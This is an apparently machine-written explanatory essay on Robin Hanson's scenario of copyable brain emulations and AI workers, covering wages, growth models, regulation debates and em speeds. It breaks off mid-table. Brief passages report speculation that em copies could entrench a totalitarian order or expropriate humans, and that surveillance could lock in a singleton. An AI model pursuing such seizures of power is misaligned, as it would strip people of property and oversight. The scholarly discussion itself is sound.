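# Economies of Brain Emulations and Copyable AI Workers: Would Competition Continue or Freeze?

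## Brain emulations, copyable workers and the question of a frozen future

A brain emulation, or em, is software that reproduces a particular human brain's signal processing closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, but economists and philosophers have written about ems for more than thirty years, mainly because an employer could copy such a worker like a file. The broader term "copyable worker" covers any software, em or AI model, that can do a human's job and that its owner can duplicate for little more than the cost of hardware. An emulation economy is one in which ems do most of the work.

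Suppose a firm has one em trained in contract law. It rents a thousand blank machines overnight and copies her onto them, so by morning it has 1,001 contract lawyers. They all remember the same law school and the same meeting the previous afternoon, and their experiences diverge only after the copying. The new copies need no training and can start work immediately.

The lawyer comes from *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), an essay by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years in AI research. The essay imagines an "upload", the older word for an em, who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her spouse, job and possessions, while the copy will start without them and may even have to borrow money to buy its own brain and body. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth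 living on those terms. Hanson argues that a few ems who reason this way are enough to keep the copying going until wages in their trade have fallen a long way.

How far it could fall depends on the subsistence wage, which for a copyable worker is pay that just covers hardware, energy and other running costs. The lawyer and all the other em copies descended from the same scanned human make up a clan. Clan members can live at different paces, since an em on faster hardware thinks faster. Subjective time, the time a mind experiences, equals calendar time multiplied by the mind's speed relative to a human's. A kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, lives through about eleven months in an eight-hour night.

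### What an emulation requires

The standard technical account is Sandberg and Bostrom's (2008) *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. *Whole Brain Emulation* begins by distinguishing a simulation, which matches a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also matches the internal causes of those results. Suppose a brain has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system with its own rule F simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. This definition is too strict, because brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, and tiny initial differences would grow until the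 model diverged from the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

The distinction also separates an em from an AI model trained on data. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. A diary contains far too little information to determine what the writer's brain is like. Hanson made a similar distinction in 1994, when he compared uploading to "porting" old software to a new machine and AI research to writing a new program from scratch. Programmers can port a program they do not understand, as long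 as they understand the language it is written in.

Emulating a brain requires fast computers, detailed scans and good models of how each kind of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Most participants in the Oxford workshop thought a model would have to represent at least the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps chemistry down to the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters. They wanted scans with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres for this. The most likely way to get such scans destroys the brain, because technicians must preserve it chemically, slice it and image the slices.

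Whole brain emulation would not require anyone to understand how the whole brain produces thought. But it does depend on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that somewhere between the atom and the whole organ there is a level below which the details stop mattering. Lasers have such a level, so physicists can predict a laser's behaviour without following its atoms. Turbulent fluids don't, and if brains are like them in this respect, emulation is infeasible.

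The economic scenario requires less of an emulation than the philosophical debates do. Sandberg and Bostrom list several criteria of success, and they separate consciousness and personal identity from "social role-fit", the ability to perform all the tasks of some normally human job. Wages depend on social role-fit, so a firm could employ a thousand copies of the lawyer even if it were still unclear whether any of them felt anything.

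Research is a long way from a human em. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goal, and their survey of five species gives this picture as of September 2025:

| Species | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | About half the nervous system | A simulated worm reproduces basic behaviours |
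| Fruit fly | Complete adult brains, male and female | Tens of thousands | Whole-brain models predict responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain | Mostly single circuits, such as eye control |
| Mouse | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About a million, 1% of the brain | Detailed pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
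| Human | About a cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Very small volumes, in patients | Human-scale runs with simplified neurons, as feasibility tests |

Mapping brains has advanced further than recording their activity. Researchers can slice and image a dead brain for as long as they like, but they have to record activity in a living animal, usually with its head held still and for minutes or hours at most. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time, in any species. The cost of mapping has dropped from about $16,500 per reconstructed neuron for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work, but the images of one human brain would still fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes).

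Processing power is a smaller obstacle to brain emulation than the lack of data. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a single current chip is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain made of simplified neurons, but does not have enough memory. Modellers cannot yet infer how a neuron behaves from how it looks, and they do not know which biological details an emulation can leave out.

The order in which the three required technologies became ready would affect how abruptly an emulation economy began. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects a broad transition that people see coming if computers are ready last, and a narrow one that surprises them if cell models are. The 2025 evidence suggests that computers are the least likely of the three to come last.

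### From uploads to AI models

Hanson's 1994 essay argued that if designing intelligence turns out to be harder than copying it, brain emulations (ems) will come first, and human minds will stay economically valuable in a new form. The essay also discussed selection, in which copies, clans or firms with traits that help them compete grow in number and wealth. Selection on values takes many generations when people reproduce by having children. Ems could multiply as fast as factories made hardware and lenders provided the money, so Hanson expected selection on values to matter again within the upload era.

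Formal economic modelling followed in September 1998, when Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, told a mailing list of futurists about a growth model that covered "uploads or AIs". The paper itself, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, takes a textbook model of a growing economy and adds machines that can either raise the value of human labour or replace it. Hanson used the model to study how wages and the doubling time, the calendar time in which total economic output doubles, change as the machines get cheaper. The equations are the same whether or not the machine intelligence began as a scanned brain.

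The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later co-wrote the roadmap, was less concerned with wages than with which kinds of minds would survive selection. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways in which freely copying uploads might compete away everything people value. In one, they outsource more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules until no conscious being remains. In the other, they stay conscious but do nothing except drudgery. Bostrom did not predict either outcome, but used them to undermine the confidence that evolution tends towards the good. He argued that if competition did lead to such outcomes, only a single worldwide decision-making power could change its course.

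Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members are willing to be deleted for the group's shared aims. Such a group could also prevent its values from drifting by regularly replacing working copies with fresh ones from the same saved file. In an Oxford seminar that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to intelligent software in general.

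*The Age of Em* came out in June 2016, and a revised paperback with 18% more text followed in June 2018. It is the fullest statement of the scenario, covering topics including city cooling, law, religion and courtship among ems. It also introduces the spur, an em copy made for a short task and then ended or retired. Hanson still assumed that ems would arrive when other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability.

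That assumption looks much less plausible now that AI models trained on data do skilled paid work, while no laboratory has emulated a mouse brain. But much of the reasoning never depended on it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* already treated ems and other AIs together as cheap substitutes for human workers, as *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of one chapter, explains. In recent discussions of the scenario, the workers are mostly AI models. It is less clear how many of the predictions apply to them, since some depend on the worker having a human mind.

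### Hanson's method and the question of lock-in

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make, then applies standard results from physics, economics and the other social sciences to one feature of their world after another. Where a quantity is uncertain, he picks the most likely value, or one simple enough to allow further analysis. He usually assumes competitive markets and light regulation. His forecast is conditional on these assumptions, and he presents it as description. "I'm not advocating for this world", he said in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. In the book's last part, however, he judges that the em world does well by utilitarian standards and recommends speeding up research on cell models, advice that readers need not accept in order to test his predictions.

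The assumption about markets deserves more attention because some people fear, or hope, that advanced AI will lead to lock-in, a state in which values, rulers or institutions stay fixed indefinitely. They usually imagine this happening through a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top that can prevent challenges to itself. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. He wrote that it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging. But a singleton does not have to mean lock-in. A democratic world republic would meet Bostrom's definition, and it could keep changing its laws and leaders.

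The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers remain and no singleton exists. *Superintelligence 17* names Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that this outcome is likelier, and his emulation economy is the most detailed picture of such a world. In it, clans, firms and cities compete hard and replace one another quickly. If cheap copying kept this rivalry going, whoever held power when advanced AI arrived could not count on keeping it, which would make early lock-in less likely. But Hanson largely built in the rivalry by assuming competitive markets, and he discusses stronger global governance only briefly, as a variation. Copying might also help a ruler keep power. The thousand lawyers could just as well be a thousand police officers with identical loyalties, and Shulman pointed out that a regime could use such copies to make a totalitarian order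 permanent.

Hanson also does not claim that his scenario would last. He wrote in the 1994 essay that the upload era would end once AI could match human minds at a competitive price, or once people learned to redesign minds, and that it was particularly hard to see past that point. In the MIT IDE interview, he said the era might last a year or two of calendar time, after which something else may happen, "I know not what". A freeze could still follow that era, even if competition continued throughout it.

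## Why cheap copying pushes wages towards subsistence

Hanson's case for very low wages starts with the contract lawyer who agrees to be copied. His argument that decisions like hers would make pay collapse across her trade has four premises: copying is cheap, a few able ems agree to be copied even though the copies will earn little, someone pays for the hardware, and nobody can stop the copying.

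Copying is cheap because a copy arrives already trained. Whether the lawyer agrees to be copied depends on the income she expects the copy to earn. She considers whether its life would be worth living, and weighs how much she would like having more of herself around against how much the extra competition would cut her own pay. From this she settles on a minimum income, and she keeps agreeing to new copies as long as she expects each one to earn more than that.

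A copy can borrow the money to buy hardware, as long as the going wage is far enough above subsistence to cover the repayments. Hanson suggests that lenders could discourage default by refusing credit to any em whose clan includes a deliberate defaulter, or by lending to the clan as a whole.

A few ems willing to make copies for low pay are enough to push wages towards subsistence. To use invented numbers, suppose human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and an em costs $2,000 a year to run. Of the first hundred em lawyers, 98 refuse to make copies who would earn less than $50,000, and two would accept $5,000. When the wage falls to $50,000, the 98 stop copying. The other two continue, because each new copy still earns ten times their minimum, and the wage falls to about $5,000. The 98 can work for that or leave the trade. There are now far more contract lawyers than before, and nearly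 all of them are copies of two people.

One willing em might not be enough to push wages towards subsistence, because she would have the low end of the market to herself and could stop copying once further copies reduced her clan's total earnings. With two willing ems, a clan that holds back loses the jobs to the other. Hanson defines "a few" as enough ems that they can't effectively conspire to keep their wages high.

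Wages would fall gradually and unevenly. Employers take time to absorb new workers, and people learn most jobs by watching colleagues, who at first would mostly be human. Early ems without good bodies would compete badly for physical work, so Hanson expected janitors to be safe for longer than programmers. A team of copies of one mind may also do poorly at work that needs varied ideas, although contract law clients might value knowing exactly what they will get. A trade in which no em has experience protects its workers only temporarily, because an em can borrow to train a copy if the wage is high enough to cover the cost of training.

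### Two floors under the wage

In the example, the wage stops at $5,000, still $3,000 above running costs, because of what two ems are willing to accept. Hanson calls such a stopping point a values limit. If someone would accept less, the wage could keep falling until it reached a subsistence limit. He defines that as the point where a further cut in living standards would damage an em's work so badly that she could not afford even the lower standard. Subsistence in this sense includes rest and comfort only if they pay for themselves through better work.

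A values limit on wages depends on attitudes, while a subsistence limit depends on technology and falls whenever hardware gets cheaper. Hanson concedes that the values limit would hold with today's attitudes, since few people who would make productive ems would work for subsistence wages. But he expects selection to lower it, because ems who accept lower wages make more copies. Investors would speed this up by looking for people who would accept low wages, since they are the most likely to repay a loan.

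Thomas Malthus wrote in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, wrote on Econlib in June 2016 that this model had been "a colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans. But he thinks it "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software, even though he is harsh about much of *The Age of Em*.

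Hanson has good reason to treat ems differently from humans. Human parents pay for a child for two decades before it earns anything, and in rich countries they have chosen to have fewer children. Even groups that want large families grow slowly as a share of the population. His example is the Hutterites, a religious community in the United States that averaged nine children per family for a century and is still tiny. The world economy has grown faster than the population, so income per person has risen. An em copy starts repaying its cost on the first day, and one clan willing to keep copying itself could fill an occupation within months. The failure of Malthus's prediction for humans is therefore little evidence that it would fail for ems, unless something keeps their numbers from growing faster than the economy. A long chip shortage would do that, and would keep wages high while it lasted.

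### A growth model with machine workers

The lawyer's story covers one trade at a time. To see what happens when machines can do any job, Hanson used the equation

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Here Y is total output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input, so that 1% more labour raises output by about α per cent. Hanson makes α, β and γ add up to less than one, which means that doubling all the inputs yields less than double the output. His main change to the textbook model is to write labour as

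L = H + U

where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace a human. Ordinary computers make human workers more valuable, as spreadsheets do for accountants. The machines in U compete with them.

A competitive employer pays a worker what one more worker would add to output, which is αY/L. An investor who buys a computer at price P needs it to earn interest at the market rate I and to make up for the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. If computer prices fall at a rate c, the computer must earn (I + c)P a year, which is also what it would cost to rent.

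As long as human wages are below that rent, nobody builds machine workers. U is zero, and wages rise with output per person, as they have in the industrial era. Computer prices keep falling, and eventually the rent drops to the level of the human wage. Investors then build machine workers until the wage and the rent are equal:

wage = (I + c)P

With I and c constant, the wage from then on falls exactly as fast as the price of computers.

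Em wages can keep falling and still be enough for ems to live on. Suppose a computer that runs one em costs $1,000, its price halves every two years, and investors want a return of 50% a year, which is plausible in a very fast-growing economy. The rent, and so the wage, is about $850 a year. Two years later the computer costs $500 and the wage is about $425. The em can buy only half as much wheat or steel as before, but she can still pay the rent on her computer, which has also halved. A human in the same job needs food and housing, which have not become cheaper.

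The model leaves out energy and cooling, which an em would also have to buy. If their prices fell more slowly than chip prices, subsistence pay would too. In the *Variations* chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson still expects ems' subsistence and median wages to fall with computing costs, because hardware is the main cost of em labour.

The same assumptions give a formula for steady growth. Let g be the growth rate of output, a that of general technology and n that of the human population. Then

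g = (a + α′n + γ′c) / (1 − β − γ′)

Before machine workers exist, α′ and γ′ equal α and γ. Once machines can do every job, the size of the human population no longer affects growth and computers take over labour's part in production, so α′ becomes zero and γ′ becomes α + γ.

Hanson chose values he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, population growth of 1.5% a year, technology growth of 1%, and computer prices that halve every two years (a continuous decline of 34.7% a year). Before machine workers arrive, the top of the fraction is 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347, or about 0.021, and the bottom is 0.48, so output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. After they arrive, the top is 0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347, or about 0.104, and the bottom is 0.23, so output grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months.

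He also considered an economy in which customers insist on humans for some services, perhaps because being served by a person carries status. If these jobs keep α′ at 0.05 instead of zero, the doubling time is 27 months. The table shows the three cases, with the remaining rates calculated from the same equations.

| | Before machine workers | Machines can do every job | Some jobs stay human-only |
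|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per year | 4.3% | 45% | 31% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |
| Machine worker's wage | No such workers | Halves every two years | Halves every two years |
| Human wage | Rises 2.8% a year | Halves every two years | Rises about 30% a year, from a lower start |
| Income per human, if humans own a fixed share of all capital | Rises 2.8% a year | Rises about 43.5% a year | Rises about 30% a year |

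When machines can do every job, the number of machine workers must grow by about 80% a year, which is the growth rate of output plus the rate at which the wage falls. At that pace, the number of machine workers doubles roughly every ten months. This is much faster than output grows, so output per worker falls even though total output grows rapidly.

Nearly all of the acceleration depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If c is zero, the formula gives growth of only about 4.3% a year, even with machines in every job. The wage then stops falling and stays at the rent of a machine. The result is also sensitive to the exponents, because the denominator is small. When Hanson raised all three exponents by 20%, and lowered technology growth so that the economy before the change looked the same, the doubling time after the change was less than six months.

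In a further variation, technology improves as production experience accumulates. Moving less than one percentage point of output from human labour to machines then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving slightly more makes growth accelerate continually. Hanson preferred the less extreme version so that nobody could attribute his conclusions to an unusual model. The direction of the result is more reliable than the figure of 45%.

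The economist Philip Trammell has examined whether full automation must lower wages at all. If doubling every input doubles output, adding robots that can do everything a person does is like adding people. Investors build more equipment to go with them, and wages need not change. Trammell finds that wages fall if returns to scale are decreasing, because the extra workers have to share the same land and raw materials. Wages can also fall if building a robot takes little capital compared with the equipment that makes workers productive, because investment then adds competing workers faster than equipment.

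Hanson's model has both features. His exponents add up to 0.77, and the computers that run his workers get cheaper every year while factories and roads do not. Trammell thinks the crowding effect is weak at today's scale, because natural resources receive only a small share of income. But an economy that doubles every 18 months soon becomes much larger than today's, and Epoch AI expects land and energy to become the main constraints on human wages in the long run. For AI workers, *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?* (Zhu, 2026) and Restrepo's chapter on the long-run effects of artificial general intelligence also tie pay to the cost of computing.

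Hanson also solved a version in which machines take over jobs gradually, since they probably would not become able to do every job at once. He ranks jobs by how much better humans are at them than computers. At any time, computers do the jobs below some border in this ranking and humans do the jobs above it. The human wage equals the machine wage multiplied by the human advantage at the border. If that advantage has a ceiling, human wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices, but wages could go on rising if the advantage keeps growing steeply as the border moves up.

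This version can explain why machines mostly raised wages for two centuries but would lower them later. The change could also be rapid. If humans' advantage over machines is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years.

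### How close wages come to hardware cost

In the simple model, the wage equals the rent of the machine, but real employers would have to pay somewhat more. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said an em's wage would cover hardware and its running costs, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job.

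Copying makes training a small part of each worker's cost. If training an em costs $1 million and 10,000 copies do the work, training adds $100 to the cost of each. The extra that comes from limited competition is harder to judge, because it depends on how many people have been scanned. If only a dozen have, one of them may be far better at tax law than the rest, and her clan can charge for the difference. As more people are scanned, the gap between the best and the second best narrows.

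In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that once there are 1,000 scanned humans whose ems compete for jobs, and 1,000 useful tweaks (small adjustments to an emulated mind), almost all wages will fall to at most about four times the cost of renting em hardware and its supporting utilities. If an em costs $1,000 a year to run, nearly every job would pay less than about $4,000. The estimate rests on Hanson's judgement about how quickly the best candidates stop standing out, and nobody has data that could test it. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some clans (groups of copies of the same person) would centralise decisions about how many copies to make, so that they could sell labour above its running cost, as software companies do with their products, and recover their training costs. That works only if members cannot break away and undercut the others.

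Most differences in pay would shrink too. Today a lawyer earns more than a janitor partly because fewer people can do the job. In an em economy, an employer could copy the best lawyer as easily as the best janitor, so Hanson expects it to employ more lawyers and fewer janitors than a human economy would. Wealth could still be very unequal, because the owners of successful clans and of hardware could be far richer than others.

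Hanson adds that ems on these wages need not be hungry, ill or in pain, because comfortable virtual surroundings cost little compared with running a mind. Caplan doubts this, and in a second, much more critical Econlib post he asks why ems' creators would not threaten them with pain to make them work harder. Hanson answers that pain seems to motivate only routine physical labour. Caplan replies that this evidence comes from workers who could quit, and points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked fast and well in fear of execution. The wage forecast does not settle the dispute because, as Hanson told io9, supply and demand determine the price of em labour but not whether an em owns herself.

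### What humans would live on

A human who can do only what ems can do would earn an em's wage, which could be far too little to buy food. *The Age of Em* therefore treats ordinary humans as retired people who live on investments. At first they own everything the em economy grows from. In the 1998 model, if they keep a fixed share of capital, their average income grows by about 43.5% a year, doubling about every 19 months, even as their wages disappear.

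The average hides the position of the many people who own little except their ability to work, which is the asset that loses its value. In 1994 Hanson advised them to diversify while that ability was still worth something, for instance by trading a fraction of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. If those funds held shares in firms that lend to ems, part of the ems' wages would reach humans through loan repayments. He recognised that the necessary financial institutions did not exist, that tax law encouraged people to put too much of their wealth into a house, and that many might fail to diversify and later demand help.

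Governments could also give people assets. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal to give every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at 18, with a temporary ban on selling so that nobody spends it all at once. People with neither assets nor state support would depend on charity. Hanson told io9 that they "may or may not" get it from other humans, and that charity from ems might be an offer to become an em.

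Some economists expect human wages to survive as well. *Superintelligence 17* quotes Tyler Cowen, who thinks that smart machines will always complement people. His example is a doctor whose real value lies in persuading, motivating and comforting her patients. He expects people who work well with the machines to become extremely rich and to employ others in many kinds of personal service. This is close to the last column of the table. In the model, if the human-only share of output is 5% instead of 25%, a sudden switch cuts human wages to a fifth of their old level. They then rise by about 30% a year and recover in five or six years. How well people did would depend on whether they could get by until then, and on whether rich customers kept preferring humans.

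Caplan objected to calling such humans marginal. They would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", he wrote, much as shareholders control a company without making its products. Hanson agreed that biological humans could own most of the em world for a while.

Hanson hopes humans would keep their property because ems would rely on the same legal and financial systems, and would damage those systems by seizing it. Caplan replied that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each em generation had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, the risk would reach about 40% in a single calendar year. The 0.5% is invented, and the calculation treats the generations as independent, whereas a property system that has survived fifty generations may be more secure than a new one. Even so, human savings would need legal protection that lasts for a very long time in em history. Hanson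 did not dispute that, and said he had offered "a reasonable hope" and could give few guarantees even for the year or two of the em era.

### Could law keep em wages up?

These results all assume that nobody prevents the copying, but Hanson expected governments to try. In his 1994 essay, he predicted strong political resistance to "machine-people" who undercut human wages. He advised politicians to tax ems and their copies instead of banning them, and to give the proceeds to the people who lost out. A ban in one country would only move the first ems to another. He added in a footnote that, if each copy counts as a person, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

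The bioethicist James Hughes thought this far too passive and called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a 2004 book. He and Hanson debated it by email in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Hanson replied that he had described a baseline with little regulation because economists usually start there, and that he had never opposed regulation or redistribution. Hughes remained sceptical because Hanson's essay had presented the outcome as good for nearly everyone.

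Hughes wanted minimum wages, a cap on working hours, a guaranteed basic income, and bargaining laws that would reserve at least 30% of an em's processing time for her own enrichment. He also supported direct limits on em reproduction. Hanson replied that any policy that raised em wages far above the cost of making an em would "prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing at all". Hughes agreed. He pointed out that laws that sent children to school instead of the factory had also reduced the economic incentive to have children, and he saw nothing wrong with that.

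Hughes and Hanson accepted the same economics but disagreed about the value of the ems that a limit on copying would prevent from existing. Hughes held that only people who already exist have rights, so the limit wrongs nobody. Hanson leaned towards counting a life worth living as a good even if it has not begun, which makes an enormous population of poor ems better than a small population of rich ones. He also asked whom redistribution should help, because a clan with a million members may be the richest in the world in total while each member is poorer than any human. Hughes thought "rich to poor" was enough of an answer, but he called the question of whether to treat a clan as one person or many a really serious problem for the future.

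Hanson's strongest argument was that a legal minimum wage for ems would be hard to enforce. If an em costs $1 a year to run and the minimum wage is $100 a year, a founder who needs 10,000 workers can hire them for $1 million a year. Or he can run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies won't report him. To catch him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an em efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product required. They would have to do this everywhere, because any country without the rule would attract the business. Hanson concluded that enforcement would require global governance, and Hughes agreed on this point.

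In the blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson argued that a high legal minimum wage would also tempt people to steal ems and force them to work in secret. He cites Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom, which spread in the sixteenth century, when new land made free labour scarce and expensive. Where free workers earn only subsistence, a slave owner gains little. This risk is a real drawback of regulation, though removing the motive by leaving every em with just enough to survive would do serious harm.

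Hughes argued that technology could make enforcement cheaper. Police cannot afford to catch every speeding driver with patrol cars, but they could with a tracker in each car, and voters could then decide how strict a speed limit they wanted. Better software should likewise make hidden ems cheaper to find.

*The Age of Em* partly supports this reply. Hanson writes that strong global coordination could limit copying but would need strong surveillance, "which is hard to manage". Yet the same book describes police spurs, short-lived copies who examine private records, report only violations and then end, so that nobody's secrets leak. It also puts most ems in a few huge cities where cooling pipes take up about half the space. Ten thousand hidden copies would be easy to miss in such a city, but a hidden population large enough to set the world's wages would need factories, power and cooling that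 are much harder to conceal.

The two men were also closer on wages than they sounded. Hanson could not imagine regulation raising em pay to more than ten times its unregulated level, from $1 a year to perhaps $10, which he described as very low by today's standards. That is low in dollars, but an em who earns ten times her running costs is far above subsistence. She could work one day in ten and spend the rest of her time as she liked. So even if Hanson's pessimistic guess about enforcement is right, law could greatly change how ems live, if some authority could apply it everywhere.

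Efforts to hold em wages up could also lead to lock-in. Countries that each set their own rules would find it hard to keep wages up because, as Hanson told io9, the em economy would grow fastest in the few places that welcomed it, and those places would soon dominate the world. Several powers might enforce a limit by treaty, but they would have to inspect one another's computers and act against anyone who cheated. A body that could search every large computer for illegal workers could also search for political rivals, and Bostrom thought such surveillance might let a singleton last.

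## Fast minds, fast growth and how long such an economy could last

Hanson estimates that the em era might last a year or two of calendar time. A kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, would live through 1,000 to 2,000 subjective years in that period. If the economy doubled every month, it would double 12 to 24 times, more than it has in the industrial era so far. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson counted ten doublings for industry up to that date, seven for farming, and nine for hunting and gathering.

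Human courts and elections run on calendar time, while em careers and customs would run on subjective time. When the economy runs short of energy or materials depends mostly on how many times it has doubled.

One month is 1,000/12, or about 83, subjective years for a kilo-em. Ten monthly doublings multiply output by 1,024 and take ten months, or about 830 years of a kilo-em's life. If the economy doubles more slowly, the same growth takes longer on both clocks:

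| Doubling time | Ten doublings in calendar time | Ten doublings for a kilo-em |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 4.6 months | 380 years |
| One month | 10 months | 830 years |
| Six months | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 18 months | 15 years | 15,000 years |

Em history could be long even if Hanson's growth rates are too high. With the 18-month doubling time of his 1998 model, output would take 15 years to grow a thousandfold. Kilo-ems, which run a thousand times faster than humans, would experience 15,000 years in that time.

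### What speed costs, and why it keeps cities compact

An em can think faster than a person because a brain's billions of neurons work in parallel, and each changes its signals far more slowly than an electronic circuit does. One processor can therefore update many simulated neurons in turn. Doubling the number of processors halves the number of neurons each must update, so the em thinks about twice as fast for about twice the price. In the blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson expects cost to stay roughly proportional to speed up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, he expects each extra 1% of speed to cost more than 1% extra, up to a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed.

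Very slow ems cost more than this rule implies. An em at half speed needs half as much computation but the same storage for her memories. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that slowing her down saves little once storage is the main expense.

Between these extremes, the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed. If an em costs $1,000 a year to run at human speed, a kilo-em, which runs 1,000 times faster, costs about $1 million a year, or still $1,000 per subjective year. A client who wants 83 years of legal work done within a month can hire 1,000 human-speed lawyers or one kilo-em for the same money.

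Hanson considers it a myth that fast minds would greatly speed up growth in the em economy. Replacing a thousand ems with one that runs a thousand times faster leaves the total amount of labour and its cost unchanged. Physical processes do not speed up either. An em running at 1,000 times human speed that needs an hour of work from a machine tool waits 1,000 subjective hours, or nearly six weeks. Speed is worth paying for when a task is hard to divide or when rivals are racing each other. Hanson thinks firms might have one very fast em write all the parts of a large program, or fill the top thousand management jobs.

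Robin Hanson's best guess for the typical em speed, which he repeated on The Jim Rutt Show, is roughly 1,000 times human speed. *The Age of Em* puts it within a factor of four of that, between 250 and 4,000 times. One reason to run this fast is that jobs would change so quickly. If output doubled every month, an em working at human speed would see the economy grow 4,000-fold in her first year, and her training would be out of date almost at once. An em running 1,000 times faster would experience 83 years between doublings, long enough for a whole career.

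Signal delay limits how fast ems would want to run. A person can react in about a tenth of a second at best. For a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, the equivalent is a tenth of a millisecond, in which light travels 30 km. Because a signal has to go there and back, two kilo-ems must be within about 15 km of each other to talk without noticing a delay. Hanson gives the same figure. The limit is under 4 km at 4,000 times human speed and 60 km at 250 times. A kilo-em in London who asked one in New York a question would wait at least 37 subjective seconds for the answer.

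Fast ems who work together would therefore crowd into compact cities. Congestion is one of the main limits on city size today. According to Hanson's *Brain emulation economies* (2015), doubling a city's population raises output per person by about 10% but raises congestion costs per person by 34%. Ems could meet in virtual reality without moving their hardware, so Hanson expects most of them to live in a few huge, dense cities, or even one. Moving goods would still be slow. A van that crosses 15 km of city at 50 km/h takes 18 minutes, which a kilo-em would experience as twelve and a half days, so firms would make most things close to where they needed them.

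*Variations* includes a slow decline in typical speeds because signals take longer to cross cities as they spread. The estimate of 1,000 times human speed also depends partly on the growth forecast. If the economy doubled once a year, an em would need to run at only 83 times human speed to fit the same career between doublings, and could talk comfortably with colleagues 180 km away. Speed would still help in management and negotiation, but the case for a figure near 1,000 would be weaker.

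### Where the monthly doubling comes from

Hanson has two arguments for a doubling time of weeks to a month, one from factories and one from history. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he writes that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. The economy cannot grow that fast today because new machines need workers, whose numbers grow much more slowly. If factories could make the workers as well, labour would no longer limit growth.

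Economists call this an AK model, after the equation Y = AK, where Y is annual output, K is all capital (including the hardware that ems run on) and A is annual output per unit of capital. If owners reinvest a share s of output and capital wears out at a rate d, the capital stock grows at the rate sA − d. That rate does not fall as K grows, because the number of workers grows along with the number of machines. Hanson's 1998 model used the more cautious assumption of decreasing returns to scale.

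The historical argument starts from a reconstruction of world output over two million years. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this series with three periods of steady exponential growth. To join one period's output x to the next period's output y, he used the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The faster-growing part takes over abruptly when a is large and gradually when a is close to zero. He estimated a at 2.4 for the start of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for the start of industry, which helped farming as well as replacing it.

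| Era | Doubling time | Doublings of output during the era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
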